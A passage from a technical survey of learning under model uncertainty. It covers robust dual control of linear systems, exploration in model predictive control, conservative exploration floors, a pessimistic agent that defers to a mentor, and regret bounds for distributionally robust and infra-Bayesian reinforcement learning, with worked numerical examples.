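The matrix *K* steers the system. The term *e* is random noise whose only purpose is to reveal more about *A* and *B*.

The controller starts with estimates of *A* and *B* and an ellipsoid of plausible values around them. If *z*<sub>t</sub> is the column that stacks *x*<sub>t</sub> and *u*<sub>t</sub>, the matrix that sets the size and shape of the ellipsoid is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 c}\sum_t z_t z_t^\top$$

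Here σ² is the variance of the disturbances, and *c* grows with the confidence the designer requires. A larger *D* means a smaller ellipsoid. If the only unknown is a single number that multiplies the input, the ellipsoid is the interval within 1/√*D* of the estimate.

If the ellipsoid stayed the same for the whole run, noise would only add to the worst-case cost, and the best policy would use none. Umenberger and colleagues therefore forecast how the planned inputs will change it. After an epoch of *T* steps,

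$$D_{\text{next}} \approx D + \frac{T}{\sigma^2 c}\,\Xi$$

where Ξ is the average product of states and inputs that the planned policy should produce. The planner computes the worst-case cost of each later epoch over the smaller ellipsoid and minimises the total for all epochs. Noise is worth adding if it lowers the later worst-case costs by more than it raises the present one.

A small example shows the trade-off. The system is *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> + *bu*<sub>t</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub>, where the disturbances *w*<sub>t</sub> have variance 1 and the cost is the squared state. The estimate of *b* is 1, and the plausible range is 0.5 to 1.5. The controller applies −*x* plus noise for 10 steps, then updates the range and runs for another 1,000 steps without noise. The table uses long-run average costs, a 95% confidence level and data forecast by assuming that *b* is 1.

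| Variance of the noise | Worst-case cost, first 10 steps | Forecast range for *b* | Worst-case cost, next 1,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 1,178.5 | 1,191.8 |
| 0.5 | 28.3 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 1,121.9 | 1,150.2 |
| 1.5 | 58.3 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 1,074.6 | 1,132.9 |
| 5 | 163.3 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 1,031.6 | 1,194.9 |

Even without added noise, the range narrows because ordinary control also produces data. A noise variance of about 1.5 gives the lowest total, while a variance of 5 is worse than no noise. If the later phase lasted less than about 180 steps, adding no noise would be best.

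### What the forecast assumes

The forecast keeps the estimates of *A* and *B* at their present values. Predicting how they will change would require difficult integrals and make the problem non-convex, so a solver would no longer be guaranteed to find the best plan. In effect, the forecast assumes that new data will confirm the current estimate and narrow the range of possible models around it.

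This assumption is milder than a strict worst case. In the ten-step example with one risky arm, a controller using a forecast that held the estimate fixed at a favourable value would try the arm, whereas the worst-case controller would not. The forecast can also overestimate how much data will arrive, because it takes the variation of the state from the worst-case calculation, and a better-behaved system varies less and so provides less information.

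The cost guarantee for the current epoch does not depend on the forecast, because the planner recomputes the ellipsoid from real data at the start of each epoch. With the chosen probability, the new policy's long-run average cost stays below the computed worst case. But the planner minimises this worst case rather than keeping it under a cap set by the designer. In the example, the best plan raises the worst-case cost of the first phase from 13.3 to 58.3.

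Umenberger and colleagues find the plan by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. To put the problem in this form, they must fix certain multipliers beforehand, and they get the values by solving the version without exploration. The controller applies the plan for one epoch, collects data and plans again.

The planned controller was tested on a simulated system with three states and two inputs, in 100 trials of 1,000 steps. One baseline was the worst-case controller without noise. Another added the most noise possible while keeping the same worst-case cost in the current epoch as the planned controller. The planned controller had the lowest total cost, both on the true system and in two worst-case calculations. The controller without noise often had lower costs in the early epochs and higher costs in the later ones. The controller with the most noise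 reduced overall uncertainty more than the planned one did but had a higher total cost, which suggests that the planned noise was directed at reducing uncertainty about the parameters that mattered for control.

A second test connected a real servo motor to a simulated system. In five 2.5-second trials, it compared the planned controller only with the noisy baseline, which again performed worse. The simulations also started with data from 500 short experiments, so the uncertainty was already small enough for a robust controller to work.

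### Choosing when and how to explore

An average cost over a long epoch does not show when the controller should explore within that epoch. *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (Iannelli, Khosravi and Smith, 2019) lets both the feedback matrix and the noise change at every step of a fixed-length run.

With a fixed ellipsoid, the robust controller adds no noise. In a 100-step example, its computed worst-case cost was about 240, against about 80 for a controller that could rely on the estimated model. When the policy could shrink the ellipsoid, it explored for roughly the first 20 steps and then stopped.

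In that example the controller explored by changing its feedback matrix, without adding noise, so that its reactions to ordinary disturbances became more informative. In another example, where the system was closer to instability and one part of its motion was hard to influence, the controller used both altered feedback and noise. Iannelli and colleagues conclude that a controller should prefer altered feedback where it is enough. Their examples show the planned policies but not the policies' costs over repeated runs of the true system.

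Another experiment tested a simpler scheme on two random systems. The controller applied pure noise up to a switching time and then followed a rule based on the resulting estimate. Each system had a best switching time, but it depended on the true dynamics, which a designer would not know beforehand.

### Guaranteeing the amount of information

A designer may instead want to know before an experiment that it will yield enough information. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (2024) minimises the energy of the input subject to a required accuracy. It builds the input from oscillations at chosen frequencies and uses a semidefinite program to pick their amplitudes. After the experiment, the remaining uncertainty is within the designer's bound, even though the method assumes no probability distribution for the disturbances.

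The effect of an oscillation on the system depends on the matrices that the experiment is meant to identify, so the program has to choose amplitudes that work for every plausible system. This is possible only if the initial uncertainty is small enough. *Beyond Asymptotics* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for random disturbances. It holds for a finite amount of data with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designer chooses δ.

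These guarantees cover the model's accuracy but not how well the system performs, so the designer still has to work out how accurate the model must be for the later controller. If the requirement is too strict, exploration wastes energy gathering information that makes no difference to that controller.

### Good performance for the likely system, stability for all

A controller that minimises the worst-case cost can perform poorly if the true system is close to the nominal model. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (Umenberger and Schön, 2019) instead minimises the cost for the nominal model and requires only that the controller stabilise every system in the ellipsoid.

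Suppose that a system's state follows *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1.2*x*<sub>t</sub> + *bu*<sub>t</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub>, where *u*<sub>t</sub> is the input and the disturbances *w*<sub>t</sub> have variance 1. The estimate of *b* is 1, and its plausible range is 0.4 to 1.6. The controller applies *u*<sub>t</sub> = −*kx*<sub>t</sub> and must keep the state from growing without limit. The objective is to minimize the average squared input, since large inputs are the main concern.

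| Design | *k* | Cost if *b* = 1 | Cost if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.37 | 0.44 | Unlimited |
| Nominal cost with robust stability | 0.51 | 0.50 | 32.6 |
| Worst-case cost | 0.92 | 0.91 | 2.75 |

If *b* is 0.4, the certainty-equivalent controller is too weak and the state grows by about 5% per step. Stability for the whole range requires *k* to be above 0.5, and the design in the middle row is just above that. Its cost is only slightly higher than that of certainty equivalence if the estimate is right. If *b* is 0.4, it is stable, but its cost is almost twelve times that of the worst-case design. A controller can therefore be stable for every model and still have an unacceptable cost for some of them.

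This design also gives the controller a reason to learn. If data narrowed *b* to between 0.6 and 1.4, any *k* above 0.33 would be safe, and the controller could use the certainty-equivalent value. Information is therefore useful when it rules out the models that prevent the controller from using the rule it would otherwise prefer.

Umenberger and Schön plan for one learning phase and one later phase, again by forecasting a smaller ellipsoid around a fixed estimate. To guarantee stability, they limit how strongly the system can amplify the error in the model. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it may reject some safe controllers. (They allow the amplification to equal 1, but stability requires it to be strictly less. In the example, *k* = 0.5 would meet their condition, yet with *b* = 0.4 the state would not settle.)

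The paper argues that worst-case designs can be too conservative in practice, but its experiment does not include one. The experiment compares the new controller with a version that does no deliberate exploration and with one that adds untargeted noise. Over 1,000 repetitions of a 100-step problem, the new controller had the lowest total cost. The noisy version did slightly better in the later phase, but not by enough to offset the cost of its noise. The results support targeted exploration but do not show how much switching from worst-case to nominal cost contributes.

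### Exploring inside a predictive controller

Many industrial controllers use model predictive control. At each step they plan a short sequence of inputs, apply the first one and plan again from the new state. The plan must stay within limits such as a maximum pressure or the range of a valve. In a robust version, it must stay within these limits for every plausible model and disturbance.

A controller that learns passively may never improve its model, because a system that has reached a steady state may produce no informative data (*Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference*, 2023). Designers can force the input to keep varying, but Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, warn that this may cause too much probing once the uncertainty is small. Designers can also penalise the uncertainty of the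 estimates, but this requires tuning, and more accurate estimates don't always improve control.

Parsi and colleagues instead include a predicted worst-case cost in the objective, much as Umenberger and colleagues do. Their controller keeps a set of parameters that fit all the data and predicts how each planned input would affect the set's size. It probes where a smaller set would lower the worst-case cost, and keeps the states and inputs within their limits throughout. *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (2025) also makes the predicted parameter bounds depend on the planned inputs.

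Another approach is to solve the control problem first and explore with whatever freedom it leaves. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) first computes a tube, a sequence of regions in which the future state must stay. A second optimisation then keeps the predicted state inside the tube while picking the inputs that score highest on a measure of information. The designer chooses this measure, which could be the predicted reduction in the variance of the estimates. Perturbations of a limited size leave the main control problem solvable at the next step, so exploring cannot leave the controller without an admissible plan.

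Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok's *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (2025) uses a Gaussian process for systems whose unknown part cannot be reduced to a few parameters. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and measures how uncertain the estimate is at each point. The controller can steer towards states where the uncertainty is high or towards its target. A contingency plan ensures that it can meet the constraints even if the learned model is wrong. The paper demonstrates the method in a numerical study.

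Constraint guarantees protect the pressure limit or the valve's range, but they don't bound how much ordinary performance the controller may give up to learn. *Augmenting MPC Schemes With Active Learning* (Soloperto, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2020) addresses this by combining active learning with a performance guarantee.

### A floor on performance

Performance limits are easiest to state when the designer already has a safe policy. Conservative bandit algorithms explore only while their return stays above a chosen fraction of what a default option would have produced. Conservative exploration in reinforcement learning extends this rule to systems with states.

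In the ten-step example with one risky arm, always playing safe earns 4. A floor of 90% of that return requires at least 3.6 in every model. Trying the risky arm once and then returning to the safe one earns 3.6 if the trial fails, and a second failed trial would reduce the total to 3.2. The floor therefore allows exactly one trial, which is enough to identify the true model.

The floor permits the trial but gives no reason to run it, so a controller that still ranked plans by their worst return would choose the safe arm. The designer has to combine the floor with a criterion that rewards learning, such as minimax regret. A controller using minimax regret with a 90% floor runs the trial. If it does not randomise, it also rejects a second trial that could break the machine and leave it with nothing, whereas a controller using minimax regret alone would run both trials.

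However, if the floor applies only to the expected return, a controller could randomise and run the ruinous trial with probability 0.1. Its expected return in the bad model would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which meets the floor even though one run in ten ends with nothing. A floor meant to prevent ruin therefore has to apply to every run.

Timing matters too. Many conservative algorithms have to stay above the floor at every step, not just at the end. If the trial takes place at step *t* and fails, the controller has earned 0.4(*t* − 1), while the floor is 0.36*t*. The controller can afford the trial only when

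$$0.4(t-1) \ge 0.36\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t \ge 10$$

By step 10, the run is over and the controller can no longer use what it learns. In a run of 1,000 steps, the same rule would delay the trial by nine steps, and the controller would lose at most 5.4 in the good model. A running floor therefore does little harm in a long run but can make exploration pointless in a short one.

When actions change the state, a controller cannot assess a trial by its immediate reward alone, because the trial may leave the system in a state from which the safe policy earns less than usual, or nothing. The controller must also consider a lower bound on the return from every state the trial might lead to, and calculating that bound requires some prior information about the model.

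### When ordinary operation supplies the data

Some controllers guarantee a minimum level of performance and still learn without deliberate exploration. Sun, Qi and Shen's *Online MDP with Prototypes Information* starts from a list of candidate models, called prototypes. In its motivating example, a hospital must choose a breast cancer screening schedule and has one model from its own data, one from a national institute and one from an international analysis.

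The task repeats in episodes, each with a fixed number of stages. At each stage, the algorithm takes the state-action pair with the most data and drops every prototype whose predictions for that pair differ too much from the observed frequencies. It then computes the policy with the best worst-case return over the remaining prototypes and follows it for one episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model is never dropped and the policy's expected return is at least the computed worst-case value.

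In the first episode, this floor is the ordinary worst-case value over the full list of prototypes, not the value of a default policy. As prototypes are ruled out, the worst case covers fewer possibilities, so the floor can rise but never fall. It is lower than it could be because the planner uses a rectangular set, which allows prototypes to mix within a stage even though only one is true for the whole stage.

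Sun and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually finds the best policy for the true model, even though it never chooses an action in order to learn. They assume that a prototype close to the truth for one state and action is also fairly close for every other state and action at the same stage. Data from any frequently used action can then identify the right prototype.

The ten-step example with one risky arm violates this assumption, because pulling the safe arm gives no information about the risky one. With those two models as prototypes, a worst-case controller would keep its guaranteed minimum reward but never learn that it could get a higher one.

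One experiment compared the algorithm with UCBVI, a standard method that explores by favoring uncertain actions, on a 20-cell grid where each move could go the wrong way. Results were averaged over 100 simulations. With four randomly generated prototypes, the robust algorithm had better policies than UCBVI for the first 2,000 episodes, and its results varied less. With ten, its policies were better for the first 400 episodes, but UCBVI's were slightly better after 2,000. The random prototypes did not have to satisfy the assumption about similar errors, so the algorithm can work without it. However, most moves in this grid reveal something about the prototypes, which makes it an easy case for passive learning.

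Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, also plan for the worst model in a set that shrinks with data. They have self-driving cars in mind, where a single failure may be unacceptable, so they reject both random exploration and optimism. Their planner calculates an interval that contains every state the car could reach and scores each plan by the lowest reward in that interval. With the chosen confidence, the plan's actual reward will be at least its score, and there will be no collision if the planner predicts none.

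They assume that the effect of the control input is known and that the unknown parameters affect only how the state changes without input. As in the minimax games with a known input effect, the controller can then learn the unknown part from ordinary operation, without deliberate exploration. If the effect of the steering or brakes were unknown, cautious driving might not provide enough data.

### Letting a mentor explore

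When a controller learns too little from ordinary operation and every trial looks too risky, it has to get the information from outside. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that can defer any decision to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing safe policy.

The agent has a prior over a countable list of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. With β = 0.95, an agent that assigned 96% probability to the good model in the ten-step example would consider only that model and try the risky arm. If it assigned 50% to each model, it would consider both and avoid the risky arm.

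To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and computes what the mentor would earn under them. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, the mentor would earn 0.9 under the drawn models, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.25, the chance that the margin is below 0.5.

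Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, with probability 1, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin and heads gives twice the reward, the agent will end up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not happened before. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action:

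$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true model μ. The proof considers a second model that is identical to μ until *E* happens and gives zero reward from then on. The constant *c*<sub>E</sub> is the prior probability of this second model divided by that of μ. Until *E* happens, both models predict the same observations, so no data can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model, and every plan that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

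The same reasoning stops the worst-case controller from trying the risky arm. Cohen and Hutter use it to protect against disasters without requiring the designer to describe them in advance. But the agent is just as likely to avoid causing beneficial events that have never happened before.

The theorem requires the agent's list of models to include the true model and the versions of it in which *E* ends all reward. It covers only events that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory. The long-run results also require the mentor's policy to be on the agent's list of possible mentors, and the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum.

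The threshold β may have to be extremely high. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and *c*<sub>E</sub> is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor make all the early decisions lowers the required β, because the data raise the probability of the true model. At a probability of 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough. But a designer who cannot name the event in advance cannot calculate *c*<sub>E</sub>, and so cannot check whether β is high enough.

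Computing the agent's decisions is intractable except for very simple lists of models. The agent is guaranteed to match the mentor only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes or how often it will ask the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in such general environments, because one early mistake can be permanent.

They also criticise standard robust planning for assuming that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. Estimating them would require visiting the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. Their own agent does not need these estimates, but it depends on the mentor to show it anything new that its worst case rules out. If the mentor always uses the safe arm, the agent can do the same forever and still satisfy the guarantee. If the mentor tries the risky arm once, the agent learns which model is true.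 The mentor then bears the risk of the trial, and the theorem does not cover a disaster that the mentor causes.

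## How much data does it take to learn a robust policy by interaction?

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees do not bound how long learning takes. For narrower problems, such as systems with finitely many states or linear dynamics, researchers have proved explicit bounds on the data a learner needs. Several of the algorithms behind these bounds are optimistic about uncertainty that more data would resolve, so they try actions whose effects they have not yet estimated well. They remain pessimistic about uncertainty that data cannot resolve, such as the gap between a simulator and the real machine.

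For example, suppose an action has succeeded in 70% of its trials in a simulator, and success may be up to 0.2 less likely in the real system. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the worst-case estimate is 0.5. After 100 trials, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sampling error at about 0.136, so an optimistic learner would rate the action at 0.636 and prefer it to an alternative that guarantees 0.55. More trials reduce the sampling error but not the allowance of 0.2, so if the success rate stays at 70%, the learner switches to the alternative after about 740 trials, when the sampling error falls below 0.05.

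The random bonus of Derman and colleagues works similarly, but each result below also bounds how much return a learner can lose relative to a benchmark, which differs between results.

### A state that training never visits

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that interacts only with a training environment but must learn a policy that also works in somewhat different ones. Training consists of *K* episodes of *H* steps each. For every state and action, the uncertainty set contains all next-state distributions within a total-variation distance ρ of the training distribution. These distributions can move up to a share ρ of the probability from some next states to others, including states that training never reaches.

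The benchmark is the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve. If *V*(π) is the worst-case return of policy π, and the learner uses policy π<sub>k</sub> in episode *k*, its regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_{\pi} V(\pi) - V(\pi_k)\Big)$$

The rewards that the learner collects during training do not appear in this sum.

Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and three steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 at each step and the bad state gives 0. The system starts in the good state and always stays there during training. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability *p* and the other with a lower probability *q*, but the learner is not told which is which.

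With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, nature moves the system from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1, and it lowers the chance of returning by 0.1:

| Action chosen in the bad state | Return in training | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| The better one | 3 | 2.79 |
| The worse one | 3 | 2.72 |

The difference of 0.07 is ρ(*p* − *q*). Training never reaches the bad state, so even a million episodes contain no evidence about which action is better there. A learner that guesses at random loses 0.035 per episode on average, which adds up to a regret of 350 after 10,000 episodes, and no learner can do better in both versions of the problem. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes to prove that, on some problems, every algorithm's regret is at least proportional to ρ*HK*.

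They call this obstacle the curse of support shift. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and here the worst-case model has a larger support than the training model. This problem differs from the reluctance to explore in earlier sections because an incentive to explore would not help. No sequence of actions in the training model leads to the bad state.

Making the bad state barely reachable during training doesn't help much either. If the probability of moving there is 2<sup>−*H*</sup> per step and episodes last 30 steps, this happens about once in a billion steps. Dong and colleagues (2022) had claimed a regret of order √*K* for environments where every state is reachable in one step, but Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid.

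### When the worst outcome is worth nothing

A learner can avoid the problem if some state has a worst-case value of zero even under the best policy, a condition Lu and colleagues call the vanishing minimal value assumption. A robot that has fallen over and cannot get up is in such a state. A system is also in such a state if its only route to any reward has a training probability of at most ρ, because the worst-case model can set that probability to zero.

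If such a state exists, nature's most damaging move is to send the probability it controls there. The learner doesn't have to learn how to act in that state, because its value is zero whatever the learner does. For example, suppose training leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 4 with probability 0.4. With ρ = 0.2, nature takes 0.2 from the state worth 10 and gives it to the worthless state, which leaves

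$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 5.6$$

Multiplying the average of 10 and 4, which is 7, by 1 − ρ = 0.8 gives the same number. This is the worst average that can result from reweighting only the states that training reaches, without multiplying any probability by more than 1/(1 − ρ). Lu and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree under their assumption, so the learner can compute its worst case entirely from states it can visit. The same limit on reweighting defines CVaR, with φ = 1 − ρ.

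Even under this assumption, the learner does not learn how to act in states it hasn't visited. If the two-state example also had a worthless state, nature would send the system there instead of to the bad state. The worst-case return would fall to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whichever action the learner chose in the bad state. The regret bound would then hold, but the learner would still not know what to do if the real system reached the bad state.

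### The algorithm and its data requirements

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues, OPROVI-TV, estimates the training probabilities from counts. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step, computing an optimistic estimate of the worst-case return:

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \min\Big\{ R(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\rho(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\overline{V}(s') + \text{bonus}(s,a),\ \min\{H, 1/\rho\} \Big\}$$

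The set 𝒫<sub>ρ</sub>(*s*, *a*) is centred on the estimated probabilities, and its radius ρ is fixed. The bonus depends mainly on how much the value of the next state varies and how often the learner has tried the action, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For one episode, the learner takes the actions with the highest estimates, then adds the new data and plans again. The algorithm also computes a pessimistic estimate, but only to set the size of the bonus.

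With *S* states and *A* actions, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, H^2 S A K}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as *K* grows. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls towards zero. The table compares the data needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source of data | Condition | Amount of data |
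|---|---|---|
| Simulator that the learner can query at any state | None | min{*H*, 1/ρ} *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Fixed dataset | Covers the states that matter for robustness | *C* *H*⁴*S*²*A*/ε² |
| Interaction with the training environment | None | No efficient method exists in general |
| Interaction with the training environment | Lowest worst-case value is zero | min{*H*, 1/ρ} *H*²*SA*/ε² |

In the second row, *C* is larger when coverage is poorer. The formulas in the first and last rows match, but they measure slightly different quantities. Shi and colleagues, who proved the simulator result in 2023, count single queries in a discounted problem, where *H* stands for 1/(1 − γ), while Lu and colleagues count whole episodes.

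The simulator lets the learner query the bad state directly. In the example above, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ten queries of each action would identify the better one with more than 99% probability. A fixed dataset can also contain this information, but only if someone has already visited the bad state.

A larger ρ reduces the data needed. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 400 million episodes for ρ = 0 and 200 million for ρ = 0.1. If nature can end all reward with probability ρ at every step, distant rewards contribute little to the worst-case return, so the learner doesn't need to predict them accurately. But the guarantee is much weaker. A policy that earned 1 at every step in training, for a total of 20, could guarantee at most (1 − 0.9²⁰)/0.1, or about 8.8.

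In a July 2026 revision, Lu and colleagues apply the method to a shop that learns an ordering policy from simulated or historical demand, where the policy should still work if demand shifts. If unfilled orders exceed a set backlog limit, the shop enters an emergency state with no further reward, so the assumption holds by design. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the order capacity and to the sum of the inventory capacity and the backlog limit. The revision also lists papers from 2025 that extend online robust learning to uncertainty sets of other shapes and to problems too large for tables of states.

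### More than one learner

The presence of other agents adds a second source of uncertainty. Lu and colleagues consider a learner facing an opponent that can change its policy between episodes. The benchmark is now the return that the learner could guarantee against both the worst opponent and the worst transitions. With *B* actions for the opponent, they prove a regret of order

$$\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, H S \sqrt{ABK}$$

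if the learner can see the opponent's actions and a version of the zero-value assumption holds.

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study several agents, each with its own rewards and uncertainty set. They measure regret by summing, over episodes, the most that any agent could have raised its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. A joint policy is a robust equilibrium if no agent can gain in this way, although it may give every agent a poor return.

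Their algorithm also adds a bonus to a worst-case estimate for each agent. They prove regret bounds for two kinds of uncertainty set but also find that support shift can make regret grow in proportion to *K*. Even without support shift, regret in some games is at least of order √*K* times the square root of the number of joint actions. Two agents with four actions each have 16 joint actions, and five such agents have 1,024, so the square root of the number of joint actions rises from 4 to 32.

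### Learning which set is true

In all these results, the designer fixes the radius ρ, and the learner estimates only the centre of the uncertainty set, using data generated from that centre. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulation. They want an agent to learn directly from a world that it cannot model exactly. In their approach, also known as infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent has to learn which hypothesis is true.

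Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, develops it for repeated choices among arms. A hypothesis assigns a set of outcome distributions to each arm. Whenever the agent pulls an arm, nature picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to it, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened before. If *M*(*x*) is the set for arm *x*, the benchmark over *T* rounds is

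$$T \max_x \min_{\mu \in M(x)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

This is the return that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what nature would do within it.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day to keep the total waiting time low. Drivers from a residential area go either to the beach or to the cinema, and both routes cross the same third road. The average number of drivers from the residential area and the average number on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

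Kosoy's formula for the waiting time implies that the city should protect itself against the split by giving both junctions the same settings, because the split then makes no difference. The best durations depend on the two averages, which the city can learn from traffic counts. Suppose every light must last between 30 and 90 seconds. If traffic from the residential area averages 0.8 units and traffic on the third road averages 0.4, all lights should last 30 seconds. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.9, residential drivers should get a red light of about 65 seconds and a green light of 30 seconds.

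### Optimism about guarantees

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed return and pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the outcomes let it narrow the set substantially, then repeats the process with the smaller set.

If the chosen hypothesis is true, the arm's average return is at least the guaranteed return. If the average is lower, the outcomes eventually contradict the hypothesis, and the agent discards it. A false hypothesis can therefore survive for a long time only if nature behaves as the hypothesis allows, in which case the agent still earns the guaranteed return.

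Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.4 and a risky arm gives either 1 or 0. The risky arm's chance of giving 1 is always between 0.6 and 0.9 under the narrow hypothesis, and between 0.1 and 0.7 under the wide one. A strict worst-case agent that allowed for both hypotheses would use the safe arm forever, because the risky arm's chance could be as low as 0.1. The optimistic agent starts with the risky arm, because that chance is at least 0.6 under the narrow hypothesis.

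Now suppose the wide hypothesis is true and nature tries to mislead the agent by setting the chance to 0.65 for 1,000 rounds and then dropping it to 0.1. After about 200 poor rounds, the overall average is too far below 0.6 for sampling error to explain, and the agent switches to the safe arm. By then it has earned about 670, compared with 480 for the benchmark of 0.4 per round. The agent is ahead because the early rounds that misled it also gave it high rewards.

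If the chance stays at 0.65 forever, both hypotheses are true, since 0.65 lies in both ranges. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis will then earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The learner benefits from a lenient environment without having to know in advance that it is lenient.

This benchmark also avoids support shift, because the learner gathers its data in the same system that determines its return. Not knowing how to act in the bad state does no harm if nature never sends the learner there, and if nature does, the learner observes what happens.

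### How fast regret grows

Kosoy proves a regret bound of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, with a coefficient that depends on the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are clearly separated, regret grows only logarithmically in *T*. This means that whenever the guaranteed reward under a false hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one, and the arm that looks best under the false hypothesis is actually bad, the two hypotheses predict clearly different average outcomes for that arm, so no average outcome can fit both.

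These results require each set to be flat, meaning that it is defined by linear equations on the average outcome. The traffic example qualifies because its two equations fix the average on the third road and the average total from the residential area. The ranges for the risky arm don't qualify because they set only upper and lower limits. That problem is still easy with two hypotheses, but large families of such limits can be much harder to learn.

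Kosoy shows this with a family whose flat sets approach half-spaces, sets defined by a single inequality. With *D* dimensions, the regret can be of order *T*<sup>(*D*−3)/(*D*−1)</sup>. Ignoring constants, that is about 250,000 for *D* = 21 and a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √*T*. A safety guarantee of the form "at least this much" can therefore be harder to learn than an exact average.

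The flatness condition also affects what the agent needs to observe. If the agent sees only its reward, and the reward is a single number, a flat set must contain either one average reward or all possible ones. Kosoy's agent therefore usually needs to observe more than its reward, such as the traffic counts on each road.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to arbitrary convex sets and to problems with states. They measure a problem's difficulty by how much return a learner can lose under hypotheses that barely differ from its current forecasts. If this loss shrinks as a power of the difference, and the learner can make good enough forecasts, regret grows more slowly than *T*. If the loss shrinks more slowly than any power, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of *T* with an exponent smaller than 1. The bounds between these extremes are loose. In one case, if we ignore the difficulty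 of forecasting, the bounds put the growth between √*T* and *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, or between 1,000 and about 32,000 for a million rounds.

The forecasts come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor, which bets against the current forecast when the forecast lies outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the forecasts stayed wrong, the true hypothesis's bettor would eventually win more than this total, so the forecasts cannot stay wrong for long. For a finite list of *n* hypotheses, the total squared error is at most ln(2*n*/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.2 for a run of any length.

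An extra bettor profits whenever the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent receives. This bettor is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the reward is actually 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but still consistent with the hypothesis.

For robust Markov decision processes with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order

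$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

when the return from any point in an episode is at most 1 in expectation under some allowed behaviour of nature. An earlier bound from research on games grew as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when *T* is above *S*⁷*A*. With 5 states and 4 actions, that means about 310,000 episodes, and with 20 states it means about 5 billion.

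The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a rate of √*T*. They cite an efficient algorithm for two-player games with that rate, but it must observe the opponent's actions. For an agent in the physical world, the opponent is only a way of describing unpredictable events, so there are no opponent's actions to observe.

### Learning which parts are adversarial

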